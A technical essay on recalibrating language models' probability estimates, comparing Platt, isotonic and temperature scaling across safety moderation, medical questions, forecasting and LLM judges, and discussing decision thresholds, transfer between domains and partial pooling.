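### A threshold of 1 in 21

Suppose a missed harm costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. If a post is harmful with probability *p*, leaving it online costs 20*p* on average and flagging it costs 1 − *p*. Flagging is cheaper when

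$$20p>1-p,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{1}{21}\approx0.048$$

A threshold of 0.5 is right only if false positives and false negatives are equally harmful. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a classifier with seven safety categories, including self-harm. Each category has its own adjustable threshold, but the default for all of them is 0.5.

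Here is an invented moderator that gives 1,000 posts one of three probabilities of harm. The last column is the total cost of its decisions at the 1/21 threshold, counting 1 for a false alarm and 20 for a miss:

| | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.80 | Average | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 4 of 800 | 9 of 150 | 29 of 50 | | |
| No correction | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.071 | 242 |
| Isotonic | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.042 | 242 |
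| Platt, slope 1.00, intercept −0.98 | 0.008 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.042 | 281 |
| Temperature, *T* = 0.84 | 0.010 | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.060 | 242 |

The moderator over-predicts harm by 2.9 points on average, and both Platt scaling and isotonic regression remove this average error. But they move the 150 posts that the moderator scored at 0.10 to opposite sides of the threshold. After isotonic regression, the moderator flags all 150, which produces 141 false alarms. After Platt scaling, it leaves them all online, including nine harmful posts that count as much as 180 false alarms. Platt scaling therefore makes the decisions worse, even though it improves the log loss.

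For most posts, the moderator was 98% sure the post was harmless, and 99.5% of those posts were. The temperature is therefore below 1, which suggests underconfidence. Temperature scaling gives the opposite verdict from the mean gap but leads to the same decisions as isotonic regression.

The decision under isotonic recalibration also depends on just a few posts. If seven of the 150 posts had been harmful instead of nine, their share would have been 0.047, just below the threshold.

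### Why a fit to all questions can miss the threshold

Platt scaling minimizes log loss, which barely penalizes small errors on the posts at 0.10. Predicting 0.04 when the true frequency is 0.06 adds only about 0.005 to the log loss of each post. An error of the same size far from the threshold wouldn't affect any decision.

Costly questions may also be too rare to influence the fit. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) uses figures from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, in which self-harm has a prevalence of 0.05%, hate or toxicity 0.14% and violence or extremism 0.79%. At the self-harm rate, a random sample of 10,000 requests would contain about five that concern self-harm. Those five would hardly affect a pooled temperature and are too few for a separate fit.

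Giving harmful examples 20 times the weight multiplies the fitted odds of harm by about 20. The outputs are then no longer probabilities of harm, and the matching threshold becomes 0.5, so the weighting doesn't simply solve the problem.

The direction of the error can also differ between tasks. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) examined language models' risk estimates on 31 datasets. The calibration curves often lay entirely above or entirely below the diagonal, so the estimates were consistently too low or too high on a given dataset. Temperature scaling can't correct such a shift, and pooling the datasets could hide it.

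Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, show that a better log loss can come with worse decisions. They asked seven models that process images and text to label content safe or unsafe, using 15 wordings of the same instruction. For two models, the wording with the lowest log loss on the training data ranked unsafe images below safe ones more often than not. With that wording, the two models made more mistakes than with a typical wording, but they were more than 90% confident in a smaller share of those mistakes.

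Across the seven models, wordings chosen by log loss caught 17.2% of unsafe test images, with false alarms on 5.4% of safe ones. Wordings chosen to catch as many unsafe images as possible within a 5% false-alarm limit caught 30.7%, with false alarms on 5.9%. When Weng and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the wording and the recalibration map together, the selected map was Platt scaling for five models, isotonic regression for two, and temperature scaling for none.

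*Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* found a similar conflict between recalibration maps when it tested language models' predictions for sepsis, gastric cancer and acute leukaemia. It measured net benefit, which is the share of patients correctly treated minus a penalty for those treated unnecessarily. The penalty depends on the treatment threshold. At a threshold of 1/21, each unnecessary treatment counts one-twentieth as much as a correct one.

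Recalibration brought the Brier score close to that of the best conventional models, but isotonic regression and beta scaling gave clearly higher net benefit than Platt scaling. For gastric cancer and leukaemia, Platt scaling was worse than no correction because it squeezed the probabilities into a narrow range. The loss came from moving some patients across the treatment thresholds, since Platt scaling didn't change the order of the patients.

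### Safety-Flag: better calibration, same mistakes

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose language models as content moderators. They are open-weight models from older generations, with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Hu drew about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful:

- BeaverTails covers a broad range of harms in chatbot exchanges.
- XSTest contains harmless prompts that look dangerous, along with unsafe ones.
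- Ethics asks for everyday moral judgements.
- WildGuard includes prompts designed to get around safety rules.
- Aegis uses a detailed list of safety violations.
- ToxiChat tests for offensive language in dialogue.
- ToxiGen contains hateful and harmless statements about social groups.

For every item, the model chose whether to flag the content. Hu took its confidence from the probabilities of the two answer options, fitted one temperature per model on half of the pooled items and measured ECE on the other half. This table gives the averages over 20 random splits, along with the share of harmless items flagged and harmful items missed:

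| Model | False alarms | Misses | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 |

All six temperatures indicate overconfidence, and temperature scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The false alarms and misses did not change, because dividing the log-odds by a positive number never moves a probability across 0.5. Llama still flagged 85% of harmless items.

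Temperature scaling also keeps the items in the same order of confidence, so people who review the half on which a model is least confident will review the same items before and after the correction. After this review, the error rate on the remaining items was 8.4% for Gemma and 24.7% for OLMo. As in Khan and Misri's tests of when a model should answer, improving the average confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

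A single temperature also doesn't account for the direction of the mistakes. The average error rates imply that Llama was right about 52% of the time when it flagged an item and 66% when it didn't, and that OLMo was right about 82% and 62% of the time. Temperature scaling lowers a 95% confidence by the same amount whether or not the model flagged the item, while a Platt intercept could move confidence in opposite directions for flagged and unflagged items. Hu didn't compare the two methods.

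Calibration error is a poor guide to cost as well. Hu calculates the cost per item as

$$R=(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FA}+\pi\lambda\,\mathrm{Miss}$$

where π is the share of content that is harmful, λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, and FA and Miss are the two error rates. With π = 5% and λ = 20, Qwen2.5-32B costs 0.26 per item and OLMo costs 0.63, although their ECEs before correction were the same.

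These costs assume that the model flags content when harm is more likely than not. If the threshold is 1/21 instead, temperature scaling changes decisions. At OLMo's temperature of 2.7, the model flags every item with an original probability of harm above 0.0003. At Llama's temperature of 9.0, that cutoff falls to about two in a trillion.

Flagging nearly everything would make sense on Hu's test set, where half of the items are harmful and a miss counts 20 times as much as a false alarm. On a site where 1% of posts are harmful, flagging everything would give an average penalty of 0.99 per post, compared with 0.20 for flagging nothing. Hu suggests that fitting a temperature gives calibrated thresholds for deployment, but that holds only if the fitting data resemble the content the model will moderate.

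Which kind of mistake a model makes can also depend on the prompt. When Hu swapped the letters for the two options, OLMo went from missing 80% of the immoral actions in Ethics to missing 2%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%.

### Does calibration differ by type of harm?

*Safety-Flag* reports ECE for each benchmark but not by harm category, and the figures vary widely. OLMo's ECE was 0.446 on BeaverTails and 0.039 on Aegis. The BeaverTails figure reflects overconfidence, because OLMo was right only about half of the time and confidence in the chosen option can't be below 50%.

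On Aegis, OLMo's accuracy was about 69%, so its average confidence must have been between 65% and 73%. If most confidences were near 70%, a temperature of 2.7 would lower them to about 58% and make the model underconfident by about 11 points.

Hu also reports ECE separately for harmful and harmless items. Llama's was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones, which reflects how often it flags items. These figures don't show whether its probabilities were calibrated, because splitting items by true label can make even a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated.

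Other moderation studies leave the same gap. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models, which are language models trained to detect unsafe requests or responses. Several guards made most of their predictions with at least 90% confidence, and Liu and colleagues concluded that guards tend to be overconfident. However, they report ECE for each dataset without a sign, so it doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 4.4 points on one set of prompts to 33.8 on another.

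*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) also reports the share of all test items that a guard misclassifies with more than 90% confidence. This helps find dangerous mistakes, but a calibrated model also makes some mistakes at that confidence.

Weng and colleagues report signed gaps between average confidence and accuracy. For the wording with the median log loss, confidence exceeded accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 points in all 14 combinations of model and benchmark. This is good evidence that the models are overconfident on image safety as a whole, but it doesn't show whether they are more overconfident about, say, self-harm than violence.

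### Medical questions

Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, come closer to a breakdown by question type. They tested eight models on questions about medical images and estimated confidence from the agreement among 20 generated answers. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 19 to 34 points. Every model was overconfident on both closed (e.g. yes-or-no) and open-ended questions, but the gap was larger on open-ended ones.

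Here a pooled correction would at least lower average confidence in both groups. For confidence that the models stated in words, averaged over the medium-sized models, Byun and colleagues report these ECEs:

| Question type | Before | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0.243 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| Open-ended | 0.419 | 0.042 | 0.035 |

The choice between these two maps mattered much less than whether Byun and colleagues corrected the confidence at all.

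*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) found errors in opposite directions. Nazzal wrote 45 artificial patient descriptions and asked GPT-4.1 nano whether Alzheimer-type decline or depression better explained the symptoms. He varied the strength of the evidence and whether it was clear, conflicting or incomplete. On the 108 trials with a right answer, accuracy was 93.5% and average confidence was 78.4%, so the model was underconfident by about 15 points.

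The model was underconfident in 11 of the 12 groups. The exception was cases with moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type decline mixed with signs of depression, where accuracy was 44% and confidence was 73%, making the model overconfident by 28 points.

A pooled correction would worsen the overconfidence in the conflicting cases. A temperature of about 0.48 would raise a confidence of 78.4% to 93.5%, the overall accuracy, but it would also raise the 73% confidence in the conflicting cases to 88%. Their overconfidence would increase from 28 percentage points to 44.

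The evidence for this exception is weak, however. The group contained nine trials based on only three patient descriptions. Even if the trials were independent and the model's 73% confidence was correct, the model would get four or fewer right about 7% of the time. Such a result could also have appeared in any of Nazzal's 12 groups.

Newer models also differ in calibration. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* found that Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy on medical questions but ranked fifth in calibration because it was overconfident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was third in accuracy and best calibrated. In Nazzal's test, GPT-5.5 answered every case correctly with an average confidence of 79%, so it was underconfident by 21 percentage points.

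Many medical studies don't provide enough information to tell whether a model is overconfident or underconfident on each type of question. *Mind the Gap* (2025) divides clinical questions by specialty but measures calibration with ECE and the Brier score, neither of which distinguishes between the two. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* reports almost no correlation between confidence and accuracy, but only for all answers together. According to *Large language models in healthcare*, a 2026 review, only a minority of studies report calibration.

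The contradiction in the storm example can also appear in predictions of rare medical events. *On-Device ECG and Vital-Sign Prediction of 24-Hour Mortality and Unplanned ICU Admission* tested a model, not a language model, that predicts deaths among emergency patients. Its predicted risks added up to about 276 deaths, but 189 patients died, so the risks were too high on average. They were also too close together in log-odds, which produced a calibration slope of 5.62. People would normally read that slope as severe underconfidence, yet a doctor using a low threshold could warn too many patients.

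A model can miss fewer harms without making better predictions. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a language model gave false reassurance about a serious complication of bleeding around the brain less often than intensive-care specialists did. It did so by calling fewer patients low-risk, including fewer of those who never developed the complication.

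### Putting a risk into words

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested whether language models can describe a risk that another model has already calculated. Each prompt contained 100 simulated probability estimates for one event. The language model had to choose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and a second phrase for how uncertain the estimate was.

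The simulations combined ten likelihoods, from 0.05 to 0.95, with ten levels of uncertainty. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave each combination to nine models in six contexts, ten times at each of ten sampling temperatures. Sampling temperature controls how random a model's output is and serves a different purpose from the temperature fitted for recalibration.

Their calibration score rises when a model uses stronger phrases for higher values and falls when it leaves some phrases unused. A model that used only four of the seven phrases, in perfect order, would score 0.71. A model could also score 1 while overstating every risk, as long as it kept the risks in order. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, while the other models scored between 0.18 and 0.78. No model scored above 0.37 for uncertainty.

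A separate check by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues shows whether models overstate or understate likelihood. It compares the chosen phrases with the probabilities that experts attach to them. All nine models overstated likelihood on average, but GPT-5.4 did so by only 1 point. Its average absolute error was 8 points, compared with 24 to 41 points for most other models.

The six contexts differed in how much was at stake and in whether the event affected one person or many:

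| Stakes | Individual | Population |
|---|---|---|
| High | Cancer, severe drug allergy | Floods |
| Medium | Gambling | None |
| Low | Restaurant recommendations | Hikes to see the northern lights |

Context changed the scores of most models, but neither higher stakes nor the number of people affected had a consistent effect. The empty cell makes these two influences harder to separate. This breakdown uses the ordering score, so it doesn't show whether models overstate the risk of cancer more than the chance of seeing the northern lights. The study also didn't test likelihoods below 0.05, so it can't show whether a model's wording would change between a 4% risk and a 6% risk, which fall on opposite sides of the 1/21 threshold.

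## Does a scaling factor learned on one set of questions hold on another?

Cross-fitting checks whether a recalibration map works on new questions of the same kind, but not whether it works with a different model or a different kind of question. In forecasting, researchers at one laboratory tried the same fixed factor on two systems and got opposite results.

### Multiplying the log-odds by √3

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several copies of a language model search the news and forecast the same event independently. A supervising model then investigates their disagreements and produces one forecast.

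Alur and colleagues report that language models hedge towards 0.5, for example by giving 0.6 to an event with a true probability of 0.85. They suspect that training on human feedback causes this. In one example, a model was asked whether a swimmer would still hold a world record a month later. It estimated that the record had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week, then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to be safe. That month included the Paris Olympics, so the caution wasn't obviously a mistake.

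Alur and colleagues correct forecasts by multiplying their log-odds by √3, or about 1.73. A forecast of 0.70 has log-odds of 0.847, which become 1.468, so the corrected forecast is 0.81. A forecast of 0.30 becomes 0.19. They call this Platt scaling, but it has no intercept, so it is the same as temperature scaling with *T* = 1/√3, or about 0.58.

They also show that Platt scaling is equivalent to a method that forecasting researchers call extremizing, which pushes forecasts away from 0.5. Extremizing raises the odds of a forecast *p* to a power *a*, and a more general version also multiplies them by a constant *d*. If *q* is the corrected forecast, taking logarithms gives the Platt formula:

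$$\frac{q}{1-q}=d\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{a}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\mathrm{logit}(q)=a\cdot\mathrm{logit}(p)+\ln d$$

The correction by √3 has *d* = 1, so its intercept is zero.

Another version of extremizing averages the log-odds of several forecasts and multiplies the result by a factor, which is equivalent to a Platt slope applied to the combined forecast. For forecasts of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the average log-odds correspond to a probability of 0.71, and multiplying those log-odds by √3 raises the probability to 0.82.

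Alur and colleagues tested the corrections on ForecastBench, a public collection of forecasting questions. The Brier score was 0.1140 without a correction and as follows with one:

| Correction | Fixed at √3 | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on a different benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic | | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

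The middle column shows maps fitted with each question left out in turn. Platt scaling kept about half of its improvement when fitted on a different benchmark, while isotonic regression kept only about a seventh. The fixed factor did better than any map fitted on a different benchmark, although the best factor for these questions was larger, at 2.27.

Training on human feedback may not be the whole explanation. In the same test, Alur and colleagues also corrected the median forecasts of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the best factor was 1.72, almost exactly √3. Combining several people's forecasts can make the result too cautious even if none of them hedges.

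### A factor for combining experts

Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, and each finds an independent clue that justifies a forecast of 0.70. Each clue multiplies the odds by 2.33, so together they multiply the odds by 5.4 and justify 0.84. The average of the two forecasts is still 0.70. If both had found the same clue, 0.70 would be right and a scaling factor of √3 would overshoot.

The factor comes from *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), in which Neyman and Roughgarden study how to combine experts whose information partly overlaps. They prove a better worst-case guarantee for extremizing the experts' average than for using the average alone. The best factor in their proof depends on the number of experts, and the proof doesn't imply that a single forecaster is too cautious.

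Their method also differs from multiplying log-odds. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* explains that it moves the experts' average away from the prior, the probability before anyone has seen the evidence. In the terms used earlier, it uses a shrinkage weight above 1 rather than a temperature below 1. Suppose the prior is 0.9 and the experts' average is 0.70. Moving the average 1.73 times as far from the prior gives 0.55, while multiplying its log-odds by 1.73 gives 0.81. The theory therefore supports Alur and colleagues' correction only when the prior is near 0.5.

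### The same factor on another system

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied a scaling factor of √3 to forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search. On 1,587 ForecastBench questions, the correction worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

The correction can worsen an underconfident model's Brier score, so the increase of 0.0025 doesn't show that GPT-5.1 was overconfident. Moving a forecast from 0.70 to 0.81 improves the expected score only if such events happen more than about 76% of the time, the midpoint of the two forecasts. If they happen 74% of the time, the 0.70 forecast is underconfident, but moving it to 0.81 still worsens the expected score. The same correction would raise the Brier score of perfectly calibrated forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 1 by about 0.007, so a smaller increase of 0.0025 is compatible with slight underconfidence.

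Averaging is one likely reason the results differ. Alur and colleagues corrected a forecast that combined several runs of the model. Yuan and colleagues describe their corrected forecasts as averages in one appendix, but the uncorrected score of 0.1517 is for single runs, and the average of ten runs scored 0.1417. Random variation makes single forecasts too extreme, as with the noisy forecasts in the earlier section on difficulty, and averaging removes much of that variation. A single run therefore probably needs less sharpening than an average. Applying √3 to the ten-run average would test this, but Yuan and colleagues report the correction only for the forecasts that scored 0.1517.

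Averaging can't be the only influence on the scaling factor, however. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) describes another system that combines several agents with different evidence. Its forecasts on the PolyGym benchmark were too extreme and leaned towards "yes", even though they came from a group. The fitted Platt slope was 0.562 and the intercept was −0.508, which together lower a forecast of 0.70 to 0.49, whereas √3 raises it to 0.81.

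The same system shows that a correction learned on one set of questions can work on another if the forecasts err in the same way. A rule that mainly lowered overconfident "yes" forecasts scored 0.2006 (lower is better) on a second benchmark, FutureX, even though its coefficients were set without FutureX data. Platt scaling fitted on FutureX itself scored 0.2069 with cross-fitting and 0.2033 when tested on the same data it was fitted to.

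The two tests of √3 also used different models and questions. Alur and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 and questions from July 2024, while Yuan and colleagues used GPT-5.1 and questions released from May to July 2026. The mix of questions can matter even within ForecastBench, where *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found a model overconfident on Polymarket questions but underconfident on those from DBnomics, a statistical database. The prompt is a less likely explanation. Yuan and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that scoring would penalize overconfidence, which should have encouraged hedging and made √3 more useful.

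### Underconfident about scientific hypotheses

A correction for underconfidence can also fail on another set of questions because "underconfidence" means something different there. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave language models up to 16 experimental results and asked for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true. The hypotheses concerned the effects of drugs on genes, the genes that cancer cells need to grow, and links between genetic variants and human traits. Half of the hypotheses in each domain were true.

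Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, but their Brier scores were 0.277 and 0.288, worse than the 0.25 earned by always answering 0.5. Igoe and colleagues call the models underconfident because their probabilities were generally too low, which this report calls under-prediction. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 would make that error worse by lowering a forecast of 0.30 to 0.19. Correcting such forecasts requires adding a positive intercept to the log-odds, which raises the probabilities.

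Igoe and colleagues fitted a separate Platt map for each domain, using half of the hypotheses to correct the other half. They also corrected three models that they had trained on this task. These are the Brier scores for Claude Opus 5 and the most accurate of the trained models, a classifier:

| Domain | Claude Opus 5, before and after | Trained classifier, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 0.338, 0.223 | 0.206, 0.203 |
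| Genes that cancer cells need | 0.292, 0.179 | 0.171, 0.165 |
| Genetic associations | 0.202, 0.197 | 0.154, 0.144 |
| Average | 0.277, 0.200 | 0.177, 0.171 |

Platt scaling lowered the average Brier score by 0.077 to 0.102 for the four models that had no training on the task. It lowered the score by at most 0.007 for the three trained models, which had little miscalibration left to remove.

Igoe and colleagues don't report the fitted slopes or intercepts, so the direction of the slopes is unknown. They do report how much each new result changed a model's forecast, and every model's changes in log-odds were larger than the outcomes justified. For the untrained Qwen3 without a reasoning step, the changes were about eight times too large, though random variation in its answers exaggerates that figure. A model can therefore under-predict on average and still change its forecasts too much in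 response to evidence, so calling it "underconfident" leaves out the second error.

No Platt map fitted in one domain was tested in another, but the table suggests that such a map would transfer poorly for Claude Opus 5. Its forecasts were an average of 33 points from the observed frequencies on drug effects and only 8 points on genetic associations. A map that raised the drug-effect forecasts enough would probably raise the genetic-association forecasts far too much.

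In a related test, Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two domains and evaluated it on the third. It kept 58% to 86% of the calibration improvement from training on all three domains, but almost none of the improvement in separating true hypotheses from false ones. They acknowledge that calibration may have carried over because half the hypotheses in each domain were true. A classifier that learns from two domains to give forecasts averaging 50% will also have the right average in the third.

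### Carrying maps between eight kinds of task

Accuracy usually differs between tasks, and *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tests what happens when it does. The study used LLM judges, language models that grade other models' answers. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a small model's answer, then gave the probability that the small model's answer was right. The tests covered eight domains, including mathematics, reading comprehension, computer code and summaries.

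The main test used eight judges with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. For each judge, Afrin and Shihab fitted maps in one domain and applied them in each of the other seven, which gives 8 × 8 × 7 = 448 transfers. They compared these with maps fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new domain. The harm rate is the share of transfers in which the map worsened the Brier score:

| Map | Fitted on | Average change in Brier score | Harm rate |
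|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | One other domain | −0.147 | 0.13 |
| Isotonic | One other domain | −0.078 | 0.33 |
| Platt | One other domain | −0.052 | 0.34 |
| Beta | One other domain | −0.046 | 0.34 |
| Temperature | Seven other domains | −0.163 | 0.17 |
| Temperature | 16 answers from the new domain | −0.171 | 0.09 |
| Platt | 16 answers from the new domain | −0.136 | 0.12 |

Every borrowed map helped on average, but temperature scaling did harm much less often than the more flexible maps. The four maps ranked the same when Afrin and Shihab had the judges grade answers from a second small model, with harm rates of 0.08 for temperature scaling and 0.22 to 0.25 for the others.

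Each domain had only 40 answers, 24 for fitting or testing a map and 16 for the local fits. The 448 transfers reuse the same 64 combinations of judge and domain, so they provide much less evidence than 448 independent transfers would. The 95% interval for the harm rate is 0.02 to 0.26 for a borrowed temperature and 0.00 to 0.24 for a local one, so the advantage of the 16 local labels is uncertain. Still, results were similar across ten different ways of splitting the answers, and the local temperature was always best or tied for best.

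### Why one parameter can travel better

Every temperature map is also a Platt map, so Platt scaling can always fit the original domain at least as well. Its intercept can cause trouble elsewhere. Suppose a judge gives every answer a 0.90 chance of being right, but only 10% are right in the original domain and 60% in the new one. Platt scaling learns to replace 0.90 with 0.10. Temperature scaling can't go below 0.50, so the best it can do is to raise the temperature until 0.90 becomes practically 0.50. These are the Brier scores:

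| | Original domain, 10% right | New domain, 60% right |
|---|---|---|
| No correction, 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Temperature, 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Platt, 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

Platt scaling describes the original domain much better because it learns the accuracy there, but it does harm in the new domain because that accuracy is wrong for it. Beta scaling and isotonic regression also match average confidence to accuracy on the data used to fit them, so they can carry over the wrong accuracy. That may be why the three methods had nearly equal harm rates despite their different flexibility.

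Some fits in the experiment came close to this invented case. In 20.3% of the Platt fits, the slope was below 0.01, so the map gave nearly every answer the same probability. Afrin and Shihab attribute this to domains where almost all or almost none of the answers were right.

Small samples also add noise. By the approximate formula given earlier, a Platt slope fitted to 24 answers has a standard error of about 0.5 if 80% of the answers are right and the stated log-odds have a standard deviation of 1. But noise can't be the main problem, because Platt scaling did far better when fitted to 16 answers from the new domain than when fitted to 24 from another.

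Some of temperature scaling's success comes from how poor the judges were. Their average Brier score was 0.414 before correction and about 0.267 with a borrowed temperature, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 0.5. The average log loss fell by 3.87, which means the judges had often given probabilities very close to 0 or 1 and been wrong. The fitted temperatures were therefore probably well above 1, and almost any high temperature would have helped.

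Better judges had less error to correct, and Platt maps fitted on other domains made their Brier scores worse. For four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, these maps raised the uncorrected score of 0.299 by 0.018 on average, with a harm rate of 0.55. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only larger commercial model in the study, they raised the score from 0.232 to 0.284. Platt maps fitted on 16 answers from the target domain improved the scores in both cases.

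A temperature learned on one set of questions is also riskier to apply to another when it is below 1, because it sharpens forecasts towards 0 or 1, where the squared error can approach 1. A temperature above 1 softens them towards 0.5, where the squared error is 0.25 whatever the outcome. For example, multiplying the log odds by √3 raises a forecast of 0.70 to 0.81. If the event doesn't happen, the squared error rises from 0.49 to 0.66.

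*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) found that temperatures below 1 learned on one collection of chest X-rays didn't consistently reduce ECE on another, and that they raised the models' confidence in their mistakes. Any temperature below 1 raises confidence in mistakes, even when the correction is right, so the ECE result is better evidence that the temperatures don't transfer reliably. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) goes further and describes fitted temperatures as highly specific to their datasets. The tests on judges suggest that temperatures are less specific than that, at least for models so overconfident that most temperatures above 1 are an improvement.

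### Decisions and labels in the new domain

Better probabilities didn't lead to better decisions in the judge study. Afrin and Shihab accepted an answer if the judge's confidence was at least 0.5 and otherwise abstained, with a penalty of 0.5. Platt maps fitted on the other seven domains lowered the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the average penalty from 0.507 to 0.728. Temperature scaling would have left these decisions unchanged, as it did in Hu's moderation tests.

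The size of the increase is hard to interpret. If the penalty for accepting a wrong answer were 1, the average penalty at 37% acceptance could be at most 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.5 = 0.685. The reported figures are consistent only if the penalty for accepting a wrong answer was greater than 1.

Afrin and Shihab show that comparing accuracy in two domains can fail to predict whether a map will transfer between them. Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.25 to half of its answers and 0.75 to the other half, and these probabilities are correct in the original domain. In the new domain, the answers at 0.25 are right 75% of the time and those at 0.75 are right 25% of the time. Accuracy is 50% in both domains, but every probability is now wrong by 50 percentage points. In the 448 transfers, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the change in Brier score after Platt scaling was only 0.25, with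 an interval that included zero.

Unlabelled answers can't show whether a scaling factor holds on new questions either. If all the new answers look identical, their true chance of being right could be 25% or 75%, and any single forecast must be at least 25 points off in one of those cases. Afrin and Shihab also devised a statistical test that uses labels to reject bad recalibration maps. In simulations with 1,024 labels from the new domain, it rejected only 13% of the maps with a calibration error above 10 points, so a small set of labels is more useful for fitting a new temperature than for testing an old map.

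## How can group differences be estimated without fitting noise?

One recalibration map for all questions can hide errors that differ between groups, while a separate map for each group may rest on very few labelled answers. A separate fit failed badly on Khan and Misri's 25 yes-or-no questions, which had only one mistake among them. Partial pooling is a compromise that gives each group its own correction but pulls it towards the overall one, most strongly for groups with little data.

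### Partial pooling on three groups

Suppose a model states 0.80 on every answer in three subjects. For each subject, the partially pooled estimate of the mean gap is

$$w_g\times\text{own gap}+(1-w_g)\times\text{pooled gap},\qquad w_g=\frac{n_g}{n_g+\sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of answers in the group, σ² is the variance of a single right-or-wrong outcome, and τ is the standard deviation of the true gaps between groups. At 80% accuracy, σ² is 0.16. If τ is 5 percentage points, σ²/τ² is 64, so the formula in effect gives each group 64 extra imaginary answers whose average gap equals the pooled gap.

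| | History | Chemistry | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 432 of 576 | 44 of 64 | 15 of 16 |
| Own mean gap, in points | +5.0 | +11.3 | −13.8 |
| Weight on own gap | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Partially pooled gap | +5.0 | +8.2 | +1.4 |
| 0.80 becomes, with one map for all | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 becomes, with separate maps | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 0.80 becomes, with partial pooling | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

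The pooled gap is +5.2 points. Partial pooling hardly changes the estimate for history because history supplies most of the data. On the law data alone, the model looks underconfident by 14 points, but after partial pooling it looks slightly overconfident. Neither sign is reliable, because both 95% intervals include zero. With only 16 law answers, the standard error of the unpooled gap is 10 points, so its interval runs from about −33 to +6. The partially pooled interval is narrower, from −7 to +10.

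The result for law also depends on τ, which is hard to estimate from only three groups. If τ were 10 points instead of 5, law's weight would be 0.5 and its gap would be −4.3, so the model would look underconfident on law again.

Partial pooling reduces the typical error across many groups, but its estimate for an unusual group can be far off. *Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion* (2025) explains that intervals from partial pooling contain the truth at the stated rate on average over groups, not within each group. If the model were underconfident by 14 points in law, the pooled estimate would average about +1 and its interval would almost never include the true value. According to *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026), this is one reason practitioners often want less pooling than a Bayesian calculation gives.

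Shrinkage can matter even with a lot of data. In Le's study of prediction markets, it reduced the estimated effect of politics from 0.156 to 0.107, because trades on the same event provide little independent information.

### A shared slope and an offset for each source

Hierarchical Platt scaling applies the same idea to a recalibration map. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* uses it for ForecastBench, whose questions come from nine sources, including prediction markets and economic databases. The corrected forecast is

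$$\sigma\left(a\cdot\mathrm{logit}(p)+b+\delta_s\right)$$

All sources share the slope *a* and the intercept *b*, and each source *s* has its own offset $\delta_s$. The fit minimizes log loss plus a penalty, $\lambda\sum_s\delta_s^2$, which pulls the offsets towards zero. If a source has few forecasts, changing its offset can't reduce the log loss by much, so the penalty keeps the offset small.

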